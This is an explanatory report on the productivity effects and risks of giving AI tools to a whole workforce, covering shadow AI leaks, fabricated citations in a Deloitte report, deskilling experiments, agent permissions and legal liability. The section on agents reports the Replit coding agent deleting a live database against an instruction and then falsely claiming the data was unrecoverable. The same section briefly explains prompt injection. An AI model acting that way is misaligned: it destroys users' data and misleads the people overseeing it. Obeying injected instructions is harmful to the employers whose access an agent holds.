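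Little of this is clearly due to AI. The faster growth is measured from three years before ChatGPT came out. If AI had added only what executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues, it would account for about 0.1 of the 2.3 points a year. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve Board staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues also judge the effect small so far and trace the pickup to causes that predate generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. Federal Reserve researchers attribute much of the improvement to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026).

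One quarter is also poor evidence for or against gains from AI. The Bureau first put the third-quarter rate at 3.6% and the rise over the year at 2.1% (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The revision of 1.3 points is far larger than the gain of about 0.1 points a year that executives in the four-country survey reported. The most encouraging figure is a 5.0% rise over the year in output per hour at non-financial corporations, whose profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. But those corporations include the technology companies that sell AI, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same period.

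Executives' forecasts are weak evidence that the remaining gains will come. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% said it had. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives they surveyed forecast their own firms' sales and hiring well, but companies have tracked those for years. The researchers plan to repeat their AI questions twice a year. If the gains are merely late, the share who see no effect should start to fall from 89%, first at the firms that adopted AI earliest.

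## What company-wide use does to risk

One accident can cancel a saving of less than 1% of payroll. The invented company that gained $440 a year per employee after paying for seats would gain $4.4 million a year if it had 10,000 staff. IBM reports that the average data breach cost $4.99 million among 602 organisations that had one between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sells security software and sponsors the annual study, which the research firm Ponemon Institute runs.

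### Company data in outside tools

An engineer who wants help with a bug may copy the code into a free chatbot through a personal account. The chatbot's provider can then keep the code, train later models on it or lose it to hackers. The company can't ask for the code back because it doesn't know it was shared. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

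The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is the broadest survey of this behaviour, covering about 48,000 people around the world. Of those who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Some 48% had put company information, such as sales figures or customer details, into a public tool, and about a third did so at least sometimes. The survey was anonymous, but people may still have understated their own rule-breaking.

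Monitoring software avoids that problem. Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices and that 67% of users did so through non-corporate accounts, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Netskope, which monitors its customers' traffic to online services, reported that a lower share of AI users, 47%, were on personal accounts in 2025. Its customers have already paid for software to control this, so they are probably stricter than most companies. In both reports, source code is the data that employees most often send to AI tools.

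Companies try to stop leaks by supplying an approved assistant, blocking other tools and inspecting what staff upload. Blocking seems to limit the number of tools each company uses. Netskope counted 317 AI applications at the start of 2025 and more than 1,600 a year later, but the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Inspection is less common, and half of organisations have no data rules for AI that their software can enforce.

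The most quoted estimate of the cost of shadow AI comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which found that organisations with high levels of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach than those with little or none. The report also found that breaches involving shadow AI cost $200,000 more than the average breach. Companies that cannot see which AI tools their staff use probably miss other security problems too, so neither figure shows how much of the extra cost shadow AI caused.

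The share of breached organisations reporting a security incident involving shadow AI rose from 20% in IBM's 2025 study to 43% in 2026, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) by the American law firm Baker Donelson. The rate among all companies is lower, because IBM studies only those that have had a breach. Part of the rise may come from companies looking harder. In 2025, 11% of organisations didn't know whether they had had such an incident, and only a third of those with an AI policy regularly checked for unapproved tools.

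### Wrong output that reaches customers

Deloitte's Australian firm had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review how the government applies welfare rules to jobseekers. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, found that it cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). In emails from DEWR, a deputy secretary called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte for an answer the same day.

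Deloitte corrected the report, stood by its substance (Malay Mail (2025)) and refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract (CFO Dive). The corrected version disclosed that the work had used a GPT-4o tool licensed and hosted by the department, according to Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*. The client had approved the tool and the data stayed on its own systems, so the case did not involve shadow AI.

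Human reviewers at Deloitte and the department both missed the false references before publication. Finding them would not have taken long, since checking a report with 150 references takes five hours if each takes two minutes. But reviewers often judge a document by whether its argument makes sense, and an argument can make sense even if a footnote is made up.

One case doesn't show how often this happens. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 56% of employees who use AI said it had led them to make mistakes at work, though 25% said this had happened only rarely. Two-thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it. People also make mistakes without AI, and the survey did not cover how many mistakes AI had prevented.

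### When volume outgrows checking

Suppose a company's staff use AI to produce 10,000 letters and reports a month, and 2% contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 80% of these 200 errors and let 40 through. The company then gives everyone access, and the number of documents triples. If the same reviewers now have one minute per document instead of three and catch only 60%, they let 240 of the 600 errors through.

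| Documents a month | Serious errors | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 80% | 120 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 60% | 240 |

Tripling the volume triples the errors that get through, and hurried checking doubles them again. A catch rate of 60% is plausible, since assessors at the hypothetical insurer caught that share of the omissions planted in their summaries. To get back to 40 errors without hiring reviewers, the company would need a model that makes serious errors in 0.33% of documents. Newer models may well achieve that on routine letters. But people who rarely find an error tend to check less carefully, so the catch rate could fall as the model improves.

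The company could also have its reviewers concentrate on high-risk documents, such as refusals of claims. Suppose there are 6,000 of these, containing 80% of the serious errors, and the reviewers have time to read 10,000 documents properly. If they read all 6,000 and a random 4,000 of the rest, they miss 200 errors, which is not much better than the 240 they miss when they hurry through everything. But only 96 of those are in high-risk documents, compared with 192 when they hurry. Any company that does this has to accept that most of its low-risk output goes out unread.

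### Reliance and lost skill

How many mistakes reviewers catch also depends on whether they could still do the work themselves. In the 2023 experiment, the consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answers relied on it too much for one task. Over a longer period, people who use AI every day may stop practising, or never learn, the skills they need to notice its mistakes.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 Americans solved fraction problems online, and about half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. After 12 problems the researchers removed it without warning and set everyone three more. People who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who never had it, and they skipped more problems.

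The researchers point out a flaw that inflated that 17-point gap. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the weakest people in the AI group passed that test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment, with 667 people, used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

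People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the experiments seem to measure lost practice and a lower willingness to try. The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and an employee whose name is on a report has more reason to make an effort. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked GPT-5 for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the tool, so this comparison shows only a correlation, although the groups had done equally well on the earlier test.

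In a randomised experiment closer to office work, Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average were not significantly faster. The study had 52 developers, and the AI group scored 17% lower on the test, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026). Developers who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Anthropic published the study although it sells coding tools, which makes the result more believable.

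The distinction between asking for help and handing over the work also appears in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People who asked a simulated assistant for help did worse once it was removed. Their later results depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked. The Argentine experiment suggested the same, though its participants did no worse after losing their assistant.

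All of these experiments were short. The best evidence on experienced people doing their real jobs comes from medicine, where software marks possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study that compared examinations 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

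The doctors may not have lost any skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures, such as the number of adenomas per examination, did not fall significantly. A later Norwegian trial, reported by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of the software. The six experienced doctors detected larger polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they had it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, then returned to roughly their earlier level.

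The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not rule out a loss. Its plausible range for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Neither study assigned AI at random.

Hospitals can at least look for a decline in doctors' skill, because they record what each doctor finds. A claims department that uses AI for every file has no record of how well its assessors read without it. It could find out by giving each assessor a few files a month to read unaided and comparing the scores over time. New assessors could work without the tool for their first months. Unaided work would take up some of the time the tool saves, and the experiments suggest it would matter most for staff who tend to ask for finished answers. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, about half of employees who use AI had relied on it for a task instead of learning to do it, and 43% had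 at least sometimes felt unable to finish their work without it.

### Agents with an employee's permissions

An AI agent that runs under an employee's login can do whatever that employee can. Most staff have access to more than they need, and common sense keeps them from misusing it. A finance clerk who got an email asking to change a supplier's bank details would phone the supplier before making the change. An agent with the same access may just follow the email, because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read.

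An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

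The agent had permission to delete the database, so the only safeguard was a sentence in its instructions. Replit fixed this by removing the permission. A large company can do the equivalent by restricting each agent's login to what its job requires and using ordinary software to block everything else.

Many companies have not secured access to their AI systems. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that AI agents' logins often carry high privileges, yet fewer than half of breached organisations secure them. Only 40% control access to their AI models and data. Among organisations that suffered an attack on their AI, 92% lacked proper access controls, compared with about 60% of all breached organisations. This difference is consistent with the controls working, though companies that have them probably also have better security staff. Prompt injection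 attacks cost an average of $5.89 million each.

Requiring a person to approve every step would make the agents useless. Suppose 1,000 employees each have an agent that takes 200 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 does serious harm. The company would have two serious accidents a day on average. If employees must approve every action, each gets 200 requests a day and will soon approve them without reading. If they approve only the 1% that no one can undo, such as payments and deletions, each has two decisions a day and might think about both. The company can reverse the remaining accidents if it keeps backups and someone notices the damage.

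### Legal exposure

A company is generally responsible for what its AI tells people. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The sum was about C$800, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers.

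Putting data into outside tools can break privacy law or client contracts. It can also weaken a company's claim to its trade secrets, because courts protect only information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Baker Donelson reports that more than one in five organisations with a shadow AI incident paid a regulatory fine. In IBM's 2025 study, 32% of all breaches led to fines, so the Baker Donelson figure doesn't show that shadow AI is unusually likely to lead to fines.

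Hiring tools create a different kind of liability, because the harm falls on people who may never learn of it. Software that ranks job applicants can learn from past decisions to prefer the sort of people the company used to hire. A biased tool can unfairly reject far more applicants than one biased recruiter, because it can turn down everyone of a disfavored kind at every company that uses it.

The first American settlements involved simple software. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 after the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused it of programming its application system to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The evidence came partly from an applicant who applied twice with different birth dates. In a larger case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many big employers use to screen applicants, for discrimination after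 he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through it. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

The main control is to compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of applicants under 40 and 21% of older ones, the ratio is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The employer then has to find out whether the difference reflects something the job requires. An employer that has never run the comparison will have trouble defending itself in court, and ignoring the result after running it will make the defense even harder. Most of the evidence on this risk comes from individual lawsuits, so nobody can say how common biased tools are.

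### Whether approved tools and training lower the total

Supporters of wide access argue that staff will use AI anyway, so an approved tool and some training draw them away from worse tools. Critics argue that wide access produces more AI work than anyone can check. Total harm is roughly the number of uses multiplied by the chance that a use goes wrong and the average severity when it does. Wide access reduces total harm only if chance and severity together fall by a larger factor than the number of uses grows.

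Netskope's figures for 2025 suggest that risk fell by some measures and rose by others. The share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, and the share on company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. Over the same year, the number of users in the average organisation tripled and the number of prompts rose sixfold. Detected breaches of data rules doubled to 223 a month, so the rate per prompt fell by two-thirds. If an organisation went from 100 AI users to 300 over the year, the number on personal accounts would have risen from 78 to 141, despite their smaller share.

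These figures don't show what caused the trend. Staff might have moved to managed accounts because companies bought licences or because security teams blocked the alternatives. The true number of violations is higher than the count, because organisations without enforceable rules detect few of them. But a customer list is usually safer in a managed account than in a free chatbot, so if many of the new violations involved managed accounts, the harm may have fallen while the count rose.

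The Melbourne and KPMG survey appears to show that rules on generative AI increase risky behaviour, such as uploading company information. This behaviour was most common where the employer banned generative AI (67%), less common where it had a policy (56%) and least common where it had none (33%). The report concludes that bans may not work.

But these percentages cover only employees who use AI, which excludes those who obey a ban. If a ban leaves 20 AI users among 100 employees and 67% of them upload company data, that is about 13 people. If a company without a policy has 60 AI users among 100 employees and 33% of them upload data, that is about 20 people. Fewer people would then upload data under the ban, even though the rate among AI users is twice as high. Companies with sensitive data are also more likely to write policies, and their staff are more likely to recognise an upload as sensitive.

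The evidence on training is more favourable but no stronger. In the same survey, which relied on self-reports, employees who knew more about AI checked its output more carefully, while those who trusted it more checked it less. Knowledge was also the strongest predictor of how often people used AI, so training may increase both how often they use it and how carefully they check it. In IBM's 2025 study, breaches cost about $192,000 less at organisations with employee training and $147,000 less at those with AI governance policies. IBM tested 30 factors one at a time, so these savings overlap. Companies that train their staff also usually do other things well, which may explain part of the difference.

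The causal evidence comes from randomised experiments, few of which concern policy or training. Experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin show that AI assistance can reduce learning and later effort, but they did not test a remedy. Only the experiment with BCG's consultants tested whether training helps prevent wrong answers, and its prompting lesson may have done harm.

A company could get better evidence by choosing at random which teams get the approved assistant and the course first. The monitoring software that already counts uploads to outside tools would show whether those teams send out less data than the teams still waiting. Inspectors could check a random sample of both groups' finished work for serious errors. They would have to estimate the total number of errors as well as the rate, because a team that produces three times as many documents can have a lower error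 rate and still do more damage.

Until somebody runs such a trial, the case for approved tools is strongest for data leaks, because they replace less secure tools and the supplier's contract limits what happens to the data. The case is much weaker for wrong output, because the approved assistant often runs on the same models as the free one and makes the same mistakes, as Deloitte's client discovered. Wide access probably adds to the risks from lost skill and from agents, since staff without a licence would mostly have done the work themselves and few could have connected an agent to the company's systems. To get the protection against leaks without the added risks, a company could give everybody the assistant at once and hand out agents only as fast as it can limit their permissions and check their work.
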